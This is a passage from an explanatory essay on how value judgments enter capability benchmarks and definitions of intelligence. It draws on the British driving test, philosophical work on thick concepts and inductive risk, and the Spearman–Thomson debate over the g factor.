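# Value judgments in capability benchmarks and definitions of intelligence

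## Basic terms of testing and benchmarking

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare what AI systems can do. The results are usually named after an ability, such as reasoning, mathematical skill or general intelligence, and psychologists have tested people for similarly named abilities for more than a century. Calling someone intelligent describes what they can do, and is normally also a compliment. Philosophers use the term "thick concepts" for concepts that both describe and evaluate in this way. This gives some reason to suspect that opinions about what is worth being good at influence the scores.

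A value judgment is a judgment that something is good, important or worth wanting, rather than a description of how things are. Test builders make many decisions before testing begins, and some are clearly not value judgments because they concern arithmetic or the time available. Which decisions in measuring ability are value judgments, and how do they affect the result? The values behind a decision matter a good deal if a different choice would make the second-best system the best, but hardly matter if it would leave every ranking unchanged.

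### A driving test from start to finish

The British driving test is a convenient place to watch such decisions, because the agency that runs it has written most of them down.

Testing begins with an attribute, such as driving ability. Unlike height, nobody can observe driving ability directly, so testers infer it from performance. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. In the *Guide to assessment and marking*, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency's manual for examiners, the standard is "a safe and competent driver". Good driving could have meant something else. A rally team wants speed, a carsick passenger wants smoothness, and someone worried about emissions might put fuel economy first.

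Then come the tasks. According to *What happens during the test*, the government's page for candidates, the drive lasts around 40 minutes, includes one reversing exercise out of a possible three, and never goes onto a motorway. Forty minutes cannot hold everything, so each task costs another. In November 2025, as DVSA's *Making adjustments to the driving test* (2025) announced, the agency cut the number of stops from four to three and the emergency stop from one test in three to one in seven. The agency had given its reason for cutting the ordinary stops in *Trialling changes to the driving test*: examiners have to find slow roads for them, which limits the time left for fast ones. DVSA counts fast roads among the greatest risks to new drivers, and there are figures on its side. Mansfield 103's *Driving test changes announced*, a local radio station's report, cites a parliamentary briefing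 on crashes between 2019 and 2023 in which someone died or suffered serious injury. Of those that involved car drivers aged 17 to 24, 48% happened on rural roads. The 48% is a fact. That time on such roads should count for more than practice at braking hard is a decision about what matters, and one reader of the announcement worried about the opposite neglect, of town centres with their pedestrians and cyclists. (DVSA answered that town driving would stay in.)

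If a driving-test candidate looks before pulling out at a junction but misjudges the distance of an approaching car, which has to slow down, DVSA grades this as a driving fault, the mildest that goes on the record. Pulling out without looking properly is a serious fault, or a dangerous one if the examiner has to step in to avoid a collision. Examiners may also ignore a trivial slip. To decide, they imagine that it was the candidate's sixteenth fault and ask whether they could justify a fail because of it. They therefore already have the pass mark in mind when they decide what to count.

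The pass line in *Driving test faults and your result* allows at most 15 driving faults and no serious or dangerous ones. A candidate with 15 driving faults therefore passes, while one who commits a single serious fault in an otherwise perfect test fails. Observing traffic can't establish that one serious fault outweighs fifteen small ones, so someone had to decide that. *Cut Scores Primer*, from the American testing organisation ETS, likewise describes setting pass lines on widely used educational tests as a judgmental process that needs policymakers as well as measurement experts.

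The last term is the use of the result. Passing a driving test lets a new driver drive alone immediately, including on motorways. An insurer or a delivery firm could use the same fault sheet for other purposes, and would probably want a different cutoff.

### The same steps with an AI system

Operationalisation means turning a construct into tasks that can be set and answers that can be scored. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a scheme by Wallach and colleagues that divides this process into stages: the background concept, or the loose and partly conflicting ideas that people attach to a word; the systematised concept, or the definition the testers settle on; the instrument; and the measurements it yields. For driving, these would be everyone's notions of a good driver, DVSA's definition of a good driver as safe and competent, the 40-minute drive with its fault sheet, and a result such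 as "seven driving faults".

In AI research the instrument is usually a benchmark, which Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, define as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, use GSM8K as an example. Its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its dataset consists of grade-school word problems with short answers, and its metric is exact match, which awards a point only if the answer agrees with the stored solution. Many benchmarks have a weak systematised concept. Just over a fifth of the reviewed papers did not define what their benchmarks were meant to measure, and almost half of the definitions in the other papers were contested.

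A harness is the software around a language model during a test. It determines what the model sees, remembers and may use. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a public leaderboard whose operator runs every model under the same harness so that scores are comparable across companies. The 548 entries are "configurations" rather than models, because one model can appear several times with different settings for how much effort it spends. Each score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting.

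A human baseline is the human performance with which an AI score is compared. About a third of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues came with one. The reference class is the group of people who supply the baseline, and the choice of group can greatly change how an AI score is interpreted. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that "superhuman" commonly means better than the average human accuracy on the questions. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of legal questions correctly, while adults in general answer 40% and practising lawyers 85%. The model is superhuman if the reference class is adults in general, but mediocre if it is practising lawyers. DVSA's examiners face a similar problem with people who retake the driving test after a ban. Most have driven for years and will enter gaps in traffic that a learner would let pass,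 so the agency reminds examiners not to penalise them for failing to drive like learners.

### Whether the score is accurate

People arguing about a test result tend to confuse three questions that need separate answers: whether the score is accurate, whether the test measures what it is named for, and whether what it measures is worth caring about.

The accuracy of a benchmark score depends largely on correct marking and on chance. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from a large pool. The standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so the model's success rate on the whole pool is plausibly between about 72% and 88%. Another model that scores 84 on a different sample from the pool may just have been given easier questions. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical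 tests to compare results. The other comparisons may still be right, but readers cannot tell which of the small gaps are real.

Testers call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, points out that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, since a benchmark can yield the same score every time and still miss much of what it is supposed to cover.

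### Whether it measures what its name says

*Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes the psychologist Truman Kelley, who in 1927 described the problem of validity as "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure". Construct validity is the degree to which a test does so. Strictly, it applies to an interpretation of a test score for a particular purpose. For example, a driving test that works well for granting licences may be useless for choosing racing drivers. Whether the consequences of using a test also bear on its validity is an old dispute. There are several kinds of evidence for construct validity.

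Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover the whole of the construct. The British driving test has a gap because the licence covers motorways but the practical drive does not include them. In AI the gaps can be much larger. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 questions from public benchmarks by the model capabilities and tendencies that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% went to hallucination (a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact) and 31.2% to reliability of performance. No questions covered evading human oversight or self-replication.

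Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. *Simulator Pre-Screening of Underprepared Drivers Prior to Licensing On-Road Examination* describes a virtual driving test that one large Midwestern US state introduced to identify applicants likely to fail the road exam. If the simulator and the examiner sort applicants alike, each result supports the other. For AI, Kearns gives the example that a model that does better than most on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, should also do better than most on FrontierMath, another one. A test also needs discriminant validity, which means that its scores agree less closely with measures of other constructs. If MATH scores correlated just as closely with scores in geography trivia, there would be little reason to speak of a *mathematical* ability. It is unclear whether capability benchmarks meet this second requirement. Desai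 and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on the capability benchmarks often agreed as closely across labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, as within them. Correlations alone can't show whether the labels mark no real difference or whether the abilities are distinct but rise together as models improve, much as height and weight are different things although tall people tend to be heavier.

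Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast a later outcome. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed about 130,000 new drivers under 25 in Ohio. Each additional failed attempt before passing was associated with an 11% higher crash rate in the first two months and an 8% higher rate over the first year, after adjustment for age, neighbourhood income and education, and other licensing variables. Each extra error point on the passed test was associated with about 1% more crashes in the first two months. The exam therefore provides some information about safety, though a modest amount. Tests of AI models rarely have an outcome as solid as a crash record to predict. Zhu took 96 configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to represent paid professional work or work with software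 tools, and tried to predict each of the four from the other eleven. A profile of three statistical factors predicted somewhat better than a single overall index, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. However, the outcomes were themselves benchmark scores, so the study did not test whether a client would accept the work.

Ecological validity is the degree to which performance on a test carries over to real settings. *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* used real road video, and experienced drivers scored higher than novices. But participants answered questions about a blacked-out screen rather than steering. Fewer than one in ten of the language-model benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-English request into a working database query. Far more used constructed tasks, such as answering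 questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe.

These kinds of evidence can conflict. Dropping most emergency stops made the British test more like an ordinary drive, but it also removed a skill that drivers rarely need but that matters a lot when they do. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that nobody can make such trade-offs without saying which practical goals matter more. That seems right when the kinds of evidence conflict, but it is less clear when they don't, because choosing a test that does better on every kind requires no trade-off.

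### Whether it is worth caring about

Suppose a benchmark score is accurate and the benchmark does measure grade-school mathematical reasoning. We still cannot use statistics computed from the scores to determine whether anyone should want more of that reasoning, or should want it more than, say, honesty about uncertain answers.

Philosophers of science distinguish epistemic values from practical and ethical ones. Epistemic values are the marks of good knowledge, such as accuracy and simplicity. A scientist can prefer the more accurate of two instruments without taking a position on how people should live. Practical and ethical values concern which abilities matter and which errors are worst. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe ethical values broadly, as considerations about which actions are worth pursuing and which outcomes are worth bringing about.

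The two sorts can lead to different pass lines. In a made-up example, 800 of 1,000 driving candidates are actually safe and 200 are unsafe.

| Driving faults allowed | Unsafe drivers who pass | Safe drivers who fail | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 160 | 180 |

The lenient line is more accurate, with 90% correct verdicts against 82%. But the strict line keeps 20 more unsafe drivers off the road, while failing 100 more safe ones. It is the better line for anyone who thinks that licensing one unsafe driver is worse than failing five safe ones, as most people might. Choosing a line by accuracy alone also involves a value judgment, because it treats the two errors as equally bad. The argument that the severity of possible errors should influence how much evidence one demands is known as inductive risk.

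A defender of neutral measurement could reasonably reply that a researcher can publish both error counts for every possible pass/fail line and leave the weighing to whoever has to act. The counts don't depend on how bad anyone thinks it is to fail a safe driver, although they do depend on what "safe" means. The DVSA has less freedom to leave the weighing to others, because it has to pass or fail each candidate.

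## Whether "intelligent" describes, rates or does both

The number of unsafe drivers who pass a driving test depends on what "safe" means, and "safe" is hard to define neutrally. It is a thick concept, because people who call a driver safe both describe how the person drives and commend it. People use thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and ought, to commend or condemn something while conveying very little about what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the difference with selfishness. People who call an act selfish normally condemn it, but many bad acts are not selfish, because a selfish act must also put the agent's own interests ahead of someone else's.

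The philosopher Bernard Williams coined the term "thick concepts" in 1985. He called them "guided by the world", because facts help determine whether they apply, and "action-guiding", because learning that one applies often gives someone a reason to act. Hilary Putnam later used them to argue against the idea that every statement is either factual or evaluative. A historian who calls an emperor cruel both describes and condemns him, and it is hard to see how to remove the condemnation without changing the description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* includes "dogmatic" and "wise" among its examples, and "intelligent" seems closely related.

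Dual-character concepts also describe and evaluate, but their two sides are independent. Someone who makes sculptures for a living is an artist in one sense, and may fail to be one in another if the work never lives up to what people think art should be. "Intelligent" sometimes behaves like this. People do say that a man with a very high IQ isn't really intelligent, meaning that he meets the test's criterion and misses some ideal behind it. (Philosophers have not settled whether "artist" expresses one concept with two sides or simply has two meanings, and the same doubt applies here.)

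In 1956 W. B. Gallie described essentially contested concepts, with art and democracy among his examples. Such a concept stands for a valued achievement with several parts. Its users rank the parts differently and know that others dispute their ranking, and the dispute can go on indefinitely without anyone misusing the word. Intelligence has this structure, since one person can put quickness first and another sound judgment. But a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates, need not be contested in Gallie's sense. Cruelty is thick, for example, and people mostly agree about the clear cases.

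### Mixed claims

Thick concepts matter to science when they are used as variables. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls a claim mixed if it is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (Prudential values concern what makes a life good for the person living it.) One of her examples is the claim that long commutes go with lower well-being.

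The length of a commute is easy to measure, but psychologists define well-being in three ways: as more positive than negative emotion, as satisfaction with one's life, or as good functioning, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. A surgeon who travels two hours to a job she loves might be irritable most mornings but very satisfied with her life. Two psychologists using different definitions could study her and reach opposite results without either making a mistake. Choosing between the definitions requires a view about what makes a life go well.

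Claims about intelligence may also be mixed. "Lead in drinking water reduces intelligence" is mixed if the definition of intelligence presupposes a judgment about which abilities are worth having. Replacing "intelligence" with "the number of digits a child can repeat backwards" gives a claim that is not mixed. Alexandrova's definition leaves out epistemic values, which are a science's standards for its theories, such as accuracy. Wanting children to reason well is a view about what is good for children, or for the people around them, so it seems to fall under the definition even if good reasoning is an epistemic matter.

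### The argument from praise to measurement

Whether measures of intelligence do presuppose such a judgment is the subject of an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. To call someone intelligent is to praise an ability.
2. Which abilities the word covers depends on which abilities people prize.
3. Anyone who measures intelligence has to settle which abilities count.
4. So a measure of intelligence carries a value judgment.

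No single work sets out exactly these steps. Anderson (2002), in *Situated knowledge and the interplay of value judgments and evidence*, discusses the view of feminist philosophers of science that social and political values do and should influence research. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li draw on that work to argue that values and interests help determine what counts as intelligence, which would explain why cultures, and experts within one culture, define it differently. They extend the argument from IQ tests to AI benchmarks. It could also apply to definitions of artificial general intelligence. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traces what people have used the concept for and takes no position on the science of general intelligence.

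That history gives some support to the premise about praise, because it shows people using the word to rate people as well as describe them. Aristotle, as Cave recounts, held that people with more reason should rule over people with less, and European colonisers later revived the idea. An article in The Psychologist describes how the American tester Henry Goddard and his contemporaries treated intelligence scores as a measure of a person's human value.

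A skilled swindler is a harder case. A detective can call the swindler highly intelligent and still wish he were stupid. The detective is praising him only for being good at something, just as someone can call a knife good without approving of a stabbing. On this reading the premise is true but rather weak. People also praise fast runners, yet nobody thinks that timing them with a stopwatch involves a value judgment, because anyone can say what speed is without knowing that people admire it.

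The argument rests mainly on the premise that what people prize determines what the word "intelligent" covers. Cave reports that eighteenth-century opinion treated industriousness and frugality as paramount, and that explanations of civilisation long gave moral virtues as much weight as intellectual ones. This shows that societies have changed how highly they prize intelligence, but not that they changed which abilities they count as intelligence, which is what would support the premise.

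Suppose a navigator with no schooling can bring a canoe across several hundred kilometres of open sea by the stars and the swell, but does badly on a test of vocabulary and paper puzzles. People on an island that depends on voyages would consider her an obvious example of an intelligent person, while a school board might place her below average. Part of this disagreement could be factual. Perhaps navigation draws on the same reasoning as the puzzles, and the test missed it because she had never seen a puzzle on paper. But if further study showed that her navigation draws mostly on memory for star positions, the islanders and the school board could agree about everything she can do and still disagree about whether it counts as intelligence. The natural explanation is that they need different things from people.

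Being valued is evidently not enough to make an ability count as intelligence, which counts against the premise. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster than almost any person, and people have paid for that ability, but hardly anyone calls the calculator intelligent. People would probably still not call it intelligent if only one existed and governments fought over it, because it does one narrow thing by a fixed procedure. The low price of calculators is therefore probably not the reason. Cave also quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who lists creativity, wisdom, leadership and altruism among the valued qualities that intelligence tests do not measure.

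A skill may not have to be useful to people to count as evidence of intelligence. Nobody needs an octopus to unscrew jars, yet people who watch one do it to reach a crab readily call the animal intelligent. They seem to mean that it copes with problems it has not met before, which is a description. But the same octopus can match its skin to a reef in about a second, a feat of nervous control that no human can approach, and people rarely cite camouflage as evidence of intelligence, perhaps because it resembles nothing humans are proud of, as opening jars does. The word seems mainly to describe something like flexible problem-solving, but in many borderline cases people's priorities decide whether it applies.

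The premise about measurement is hard to deny for any test called an intelligence test, because whoever builds it must choose which tasks to include. A narrower name avoids the problem. A psychologist who reports only that the navigator remembered 60 star positions takes no position on what counts as intelligence.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. Perhaps earlier speakers' priorities shaped the word and the tester only follows their usage, just as a translator can correctly call snails a "delicacy" without liking them. The tester makes a value judgment of her own only if she has to decide which abilities deserve to count. That happens mostly when existing usage doesn't settle which ones do, as with the navigator.

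### Taking the praise out of the word

R. M. Hare thought that words like these have a descriptive part and an evaluative part, and that speakers can separate them. Someone who rejects traditional sexual morality can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display but refuse to condemn it, and can even call it "lewd" neutrally, using tone of voice or scare quotes. A psychologist could likewise use "intelligent" to mean only "learns quickly and solves unfamiliar problems", and measure that without praising it.

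John McDowell argues against this kind of separation by imagining an outsider who has no feeling for the morality behind "lewd". Even with a list of things that insiders call lewd, the outsider could not reliably predict whether they would call a new case lewd, because only someone who takes the insiders' point of view can see what the items have in common. Likewise, someone with a long list of acts that people call intelligent, but no idea why anyone admires them, might well class camouflage as intelligent along with opening jars.

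Hare and McDowell could both be partly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an analysis by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka in which "this distribution is just" means that the distribution is good and has certain properties that make any distribution with them good. The word "just" does not specify those properties. The evaluation is a separate component, as Hare wanted, but nobody can tell which distributions are just without judging which properties make them good. If "intelligent" works similarly, a tester cannot learn which properties of minds are relevant from the word's meaning alone.

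A defender of neutral measurement therefore needs, besides separate components, a purely descriptive phrase that picks out at least nearly the same cases as "intelligent". "Solves unfamiliar problems" classifies the octopus and the calculator fairly well, and for much research that may be close enough. But she must still choose *which* unfamiliar problems to use, since the school board would find a question about ocean swells as unfamiliar as the navigator would find a paper puzzle.

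Pekka Väyrynen argues that the meaning of a word like "cruel" need not include condemnation, though most philosophers who write on thick concepts think it does. On Väyrynen's view, the condemnation belongs to the background that speakers normally take for granted. One piece of evidence is that someone who sees nothing admirable in sexual restraint will be reluctant not only to say "Isolde is chaste" but also to ask whether she is. If the approval were part of what the sentence asserts, it should disappear from the question, which asserts nothing about Isolde. Speakers can also set the approval aside, for example by saying that Isolde is chaste whether or not that is a good thing.

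"The swindler is intelligent, whether or not that is a good thing" sounds entirely natural. There is also some experimental reason to expect the praise in "intelligent" to be loosely attached. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, survey studies found that people can cancel the evaluation more easily with positive words, such as "friendly" and "courageous", than with negative ones, such as "rude" and "selfish". (A blunter denial, such as "cruel and not bad in any way for it", still sounds wrong to most people, so the linguistic evidence doesn't all point one way.)

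If Väyrynen is right, a scientist who explicitly disowns the praise in "intelligent" is using the word properly, and thick words give no reason to abandon the distinction between facts and values. This would weaken the argument about measurement less. Readers of a report that one group of children is less intelligent than another will still take it as a rating, whether the rating comes from the word's meaning or from conversational habit, and the school board still has to decide whether to test navigation.

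### Using a standard without approving of it

Ernest Nagel agreed in 1961 that social scientists use evaluative words, but he distinguished appraising from characterising. Appraising something means endorsing an ideal and judging whether the thing lives up to it. Characterising, which Alexandrova calls "estimating", means judging how far the thing has the features that the ideal calls for, without endorsing the ideal. Nagel's example was anaemia. A doctor who finds that a patient's blood count is below the standard range characterises the patient's condition, and appraises it only if she adds that it is a bad state to be in. An examiner can likewise establish that the swindler meets all the manual's criteria of intelligence without endorsing those criteria.

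Alexandrova shows how to do this by turning a mixed claim into a conditional: if well-being is good functioning across many domains of a life, then happiness can impede it. The equivalent for intelligence would be "If intelligence is what these ten subtests test, then lead reduces it." A person can assert this without believing that intelligence is what the subtests test.

Alexandrova objects that someone must still choose what to put there. Scientists could adopt whatever the community they study means by the word, but people within a community disagree, and any rule for settling the disagreement is itself a value judgment. They could work through every definition, but there are far too many, including well-being as knowledge of God. Or they could leave definitions to philosophers and elected bodies, but they would have to keep asking for instructions, because evaluative decisions recur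 at every stage, including what counts as "healthy" parental involvement in a study of children. A laboratory could reduce that inconvenience by employing a resident ethicist, but Alexandrova's main objection is that leaving definitions to others wastes what scientists learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know how institutions harmed orphans.

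These replies show that Nagel's method cannot determine which standard to use and may be a poor way to run a laboratory. But the conditional finding itself doesn't seem to contain a value judgment, and the replies don't show that it does. The condition is also easy to state for a test with a published definition and task list, though problems arise when someone repeats the finding without the condition.

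Scientists could instead give up the everyday concept. Physicists gave "work" a technical meaning under which a guard who stands still all night does no work, and this isn't a criticism of the guard. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li report that the psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham made a similar proposal in 2019. Because definitions of intelligence vary between and within cultures, Warne and Burningham want researchers to study g, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. They argue that the boundaries of g are simply a matter of "statistical observation".

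Under this proposal, nobody has to decide which skills deserve admiration. An essay in Cato Unbound explains that tying shoelaces would be a bad item on an IQ test because it is so simple that unintelligent people do it as well as intelligent ones. A good test consists of tasks complex enough that people with high IQs tend to beat the average person on all of them. Leaving out shoelace tying for this reason doesn't imply a low opinion of people who are good at it.

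Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that g covers only the most general level at which people's performance varies. Below it are families of tasks, such as those that use working memory, and single tasks, such as repeating a string of digits. Researchers disagree about how many families there are and what belongs in them. They also have to choose a set of tests before they can correlate the scores. If that set contains vocabulary and visual puzzles but no navigation, admitting only new tasks that correlate with it will tend to preserve the original choice. How much the starting set matters is partly an empirical question, and statistics may show that it matters little. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, makes a broader charge of circularity, that twentieth-century researchers kept using their definitions, measurements and explanations of intelligence to refine one another without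 real progress.

Stipulation also works only if readers accept it. *On IQ and Other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds* (Curry, 2025) examines how everyday psychology adopts scientific concepts, with IQ as a prime example. Once people use a technical term to judge each other, it can easily take on the praise that researchers hoped to leave out. "Work" in physics has avoided this, perhaps because schools don't use it to select students. Warne and Burningham's proposal seems sound for researchers who use "g" throughout a paper, but it helps much less when they define g in the methods section and put "intelligence" in the title.

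### Inductive risk

Values can affect research on intelligence even if every definition is neutral. Richard Rudner made the argument from inductive risk, which already came up with the driving test's pass line, in the 1950s, and Heather Douglas later revived it. Rudner reasoned that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Alexandrova gives the example of a drug that may cause heart attacks. Because the possible harm is so grave, relatively little evidence can be enough to accept that it does.

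Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first intelligence test, in 1905, to identify pupils with learning difficulties, and such decisions have the structure that Rudner described. Suppose a psychologist puts the probability that a child needs special schooling at 60%. If W is the harm of placing a child there wrongly and M is the harm of missing a child who needs it, placing this child has an expected harm of 0.4 × W, and leaving her where she is has an expected harm of 0.6 × M. In general, placement has the lower expected harm when the probability is above W / (W + M). Two schools can therefore agree about the child and the evidence but make different decisions. A school that considers a wrong placement four times as bad as a missed one needs a probability above 80% and leaves her where she is, while a school that considers a missed placement four times as bad as a wrong one needs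 a probability above only 20% and moves her.

The psychologist could report the 60% and leave the threshold to the school, as with the error counts for the driving test. Rudner answered that she would still be accepting the hypothesis that 60% is the right probability, and would need enough evidence for that too. This is true, but a psychologist who reports a range of probabilities and the evidence for it relies much less on her own priorities than one who reports a verdict.

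Inductive risk arises just as much for a claim about repeating digits as for one that uses a thick concept. Conversely, Alexandrova notes that mixed claims would remain value-laden even if moral considerations never influenced how much evidence people demand.

### Why value-laden does not mean arbitrary or false

Cofnas (2016) argues in *Science Is Not Always "Self-Correcting"* that moral and political considerations have already had too much influence on the study of intelligence, because people often reject theories about group differences on moral grounds before considering the evidence. That would be a serious fault, but it is different from choosing a definition with values in mind. Some of the strongest critics of value-free science also oppose rejecting theories on moral grounds. Douglas holds that values are not in themselves a guide to how the world is. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li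 want ethical values to inform the choice of tasks and standards of validity, but only epistemic values to count in evaluating research once those choices are made.

Suppose a group of islanders define intelligence as skill at navigation and predict that navigators' children will have more of it than other children. Although the definition reflects what they care about, the prediction can still turn out false.

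A definition limits what researchers can find. Alexandrova points out that psychologists who rely on life-satisfaction questionnaires cannot discover someone who complains constantly but is doing well, and those who count only pleasant feelings cannot discover a tortured artist whose life is going well. Similarly, a test with a strict time limit may miss someone who thinks slowly but deeply. Readers need to know the definition to interpret a result, but the definition's limits don't make the result false.

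Value judgments are also open to evidence, and Anderson has examined which facts can support them. In a passage that Alexandrova quotes, Anderson grants that no collection of facts logically entails a value judgment, but adds that no collection of observations entails a scientific theory either. Evidence can support both without proving them. If the islanders learn that crews lose most canoes through quarrels rather than navigation errors, they have a reason to reconsider which abilities they value.

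Alexandrova worries more that scientists will impose a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject, or fail to notice that they are using one. She describes a UK Treasury economist who insisted to a civil servant that "evaluation" simply means cost-benefit analysis. She recommends making the value judgments explicit, consulting the people concerned, and checking whether a finding still holds under the values that people disagree about. The check is sometimes easy. An octopus beats a clam on practically any list of mental abilities, so that ranking hardly depends on anyone's priorities, but whether an octopus beats a crow could easily depend on the list.

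## What the g factor shows about general ability in people

The list of abilities matters less for people than for an octopus and a crow, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists measure this tendency with correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores line up perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help to predict the other. Correlations between mental tests are almost always positive. This pattern is called the positive manifold, and the g factor summarises it. Warne and Burningham's proposal to study g instead of intelligence depends on how much the statistics establish about g.

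### Spearman's schoolchildren

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman published *General Intelligence*, the study that started this line of research. He tested how finely 24 children from a village school could tell apart musical pitches, shades of grey and weights. He also collected several measures of their intelligence, because he did not want to assume in advance which mental activity best deserved the name. Their teacher ranked them by brightness at school work, and the two oldest children separately ranked their schoolmates by "sharpness and common sense out of school". All nine correlations between the three sensory tests and the three rankings were positive, with an average of 0.38.

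At a preparatory school for Harrow, Spearman compared boys' examination results in four subjects with their musical talent and their ear for pitch. Every correlation was again positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between music and pitch. A subject that correlated highly with one other also tended to correlate highly with the rest. Spearman inferred that every intellectual activity draws on one common function, whose nature he left open, and on something specific to that activity.

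He also drew a stronger conclusion than such small samples could support. After correcting for measurement error, he concluded that the common element in the measures of intelligence was identical to the common element in the senses. Using one of his formulas, he estimated the correlation between the two at 1.01 in the village and 1.04 at the preparatory school, although no true correlation can exceed 1. The evidence for the positive correlations themselves is much stronger, because they have been found across many kinds of test and many populations.

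### From correlations to a factor

Factor analysis methods account for a table of correlations with a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called factors. In the simplest version, a person's score on each test depends partly on g and partly on influences specific to that test, including luck. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If two tests share nothing except g, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings.

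Suppose vocabulary has a g loading of 0.8, number series 0.7, picture puzzles 0.6 and repeating digits 0.5. The correlation between any two of these tests is then the product of their loadings, so vocabulary and number series correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

| | Number series | Picture puzzles | Repeating digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Number series | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
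| Picture puzzles | | | 0.30 |

Researchers calculate the loadings from the table. For example, the square of the vocabulary loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. A squared loading is the share of the variation in people's scores on a test that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which average about 44%. In real IQ scores the share may be nearly half, according to work by Ian Deary that Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite.

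When all the correlations in a table are positive, a researcher can describe them with one prominent factor, but only some tables need no other factor. In this table, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Spearman used such equalities to test whether a single factor was enough. Most sets of six positive numbers would fail this test, so a good fit is a real finding about the scores.

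### The same table without a general ability

The g factor does not show what causes the scores. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist who argued with Spearman for decades, first showed this with dice. For *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys and scored ten imaginary tests by adding up different sets of dice. The tests correlated because some dice counted towards several of them, but no die counted towards more than five. Yet the correlations passed Spearman's check for a general factor. Spearman pointed out that Thomson had planned the overlaps, but nobody who saw only the correlations could have ruled out such a plan. Thomson also warned against concluding that general ability does not exist, because the mathematics left that question open.

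Thomson's later model needs no careful planning. It treats the mind as a large pool of small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Suppose there are 10,000 equally important bonds, and the four tests above draw on 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of them. Vocabulary uses 6,400 bonds and number series uses 4,900. By chance, number series will use about 49% of vocabulary's bonds, so the two tests share about 3,136. Their expected correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900, or 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56.

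*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) explains that the expected correlation between any two tests is the square root of the product of their shares. For vocabulary and picture puzzles this is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48, and the other four correlations also match the table exactly. About 282 of the 10,000 processes will serve all four tests by chance, but these are less than a tenth of the processes that vocabulary and number series share, and adding more tests would soon reduce their number to almost zero.

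Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, thinks that Thomson assumed what he was trying to explain away. He argues that if any bond can raise the score on any test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and the model only divides g into parts. He is partly right, because people in Thomson's model do differ in how well their bonds work overall. But this overall ability is only the total of the separate bonds, and two people could have the same total with completely different strengths.

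There is also evidence against Thomson. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises objections from two defenders of g, Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they presumably use few processes. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one ability and spares the others, which is unexpected if every ability uses a random sample of the same pool of processes.

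Even so, Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, concluded that an updated version of Thomson's model competes with Spearman's on equal terms. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of how the brain works. Deary, a leading researcher on g, worked on both papers, so doubts about a single cause are not limited to people who distrust intelligence tests. A notebook page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), suggests that although correlations cannot separate the models, other features of the scores might.

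### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, which they illustrate with lakes. Someone who surveyed many lakes might find that those with cleaner water also had more kinds of fish and plants. A factor analysis would then produce a general factor of lake quality. Biologists would attribute this factor to the way the parts of an ecosystem support one another, rather than to a substance that good lakes have more of.

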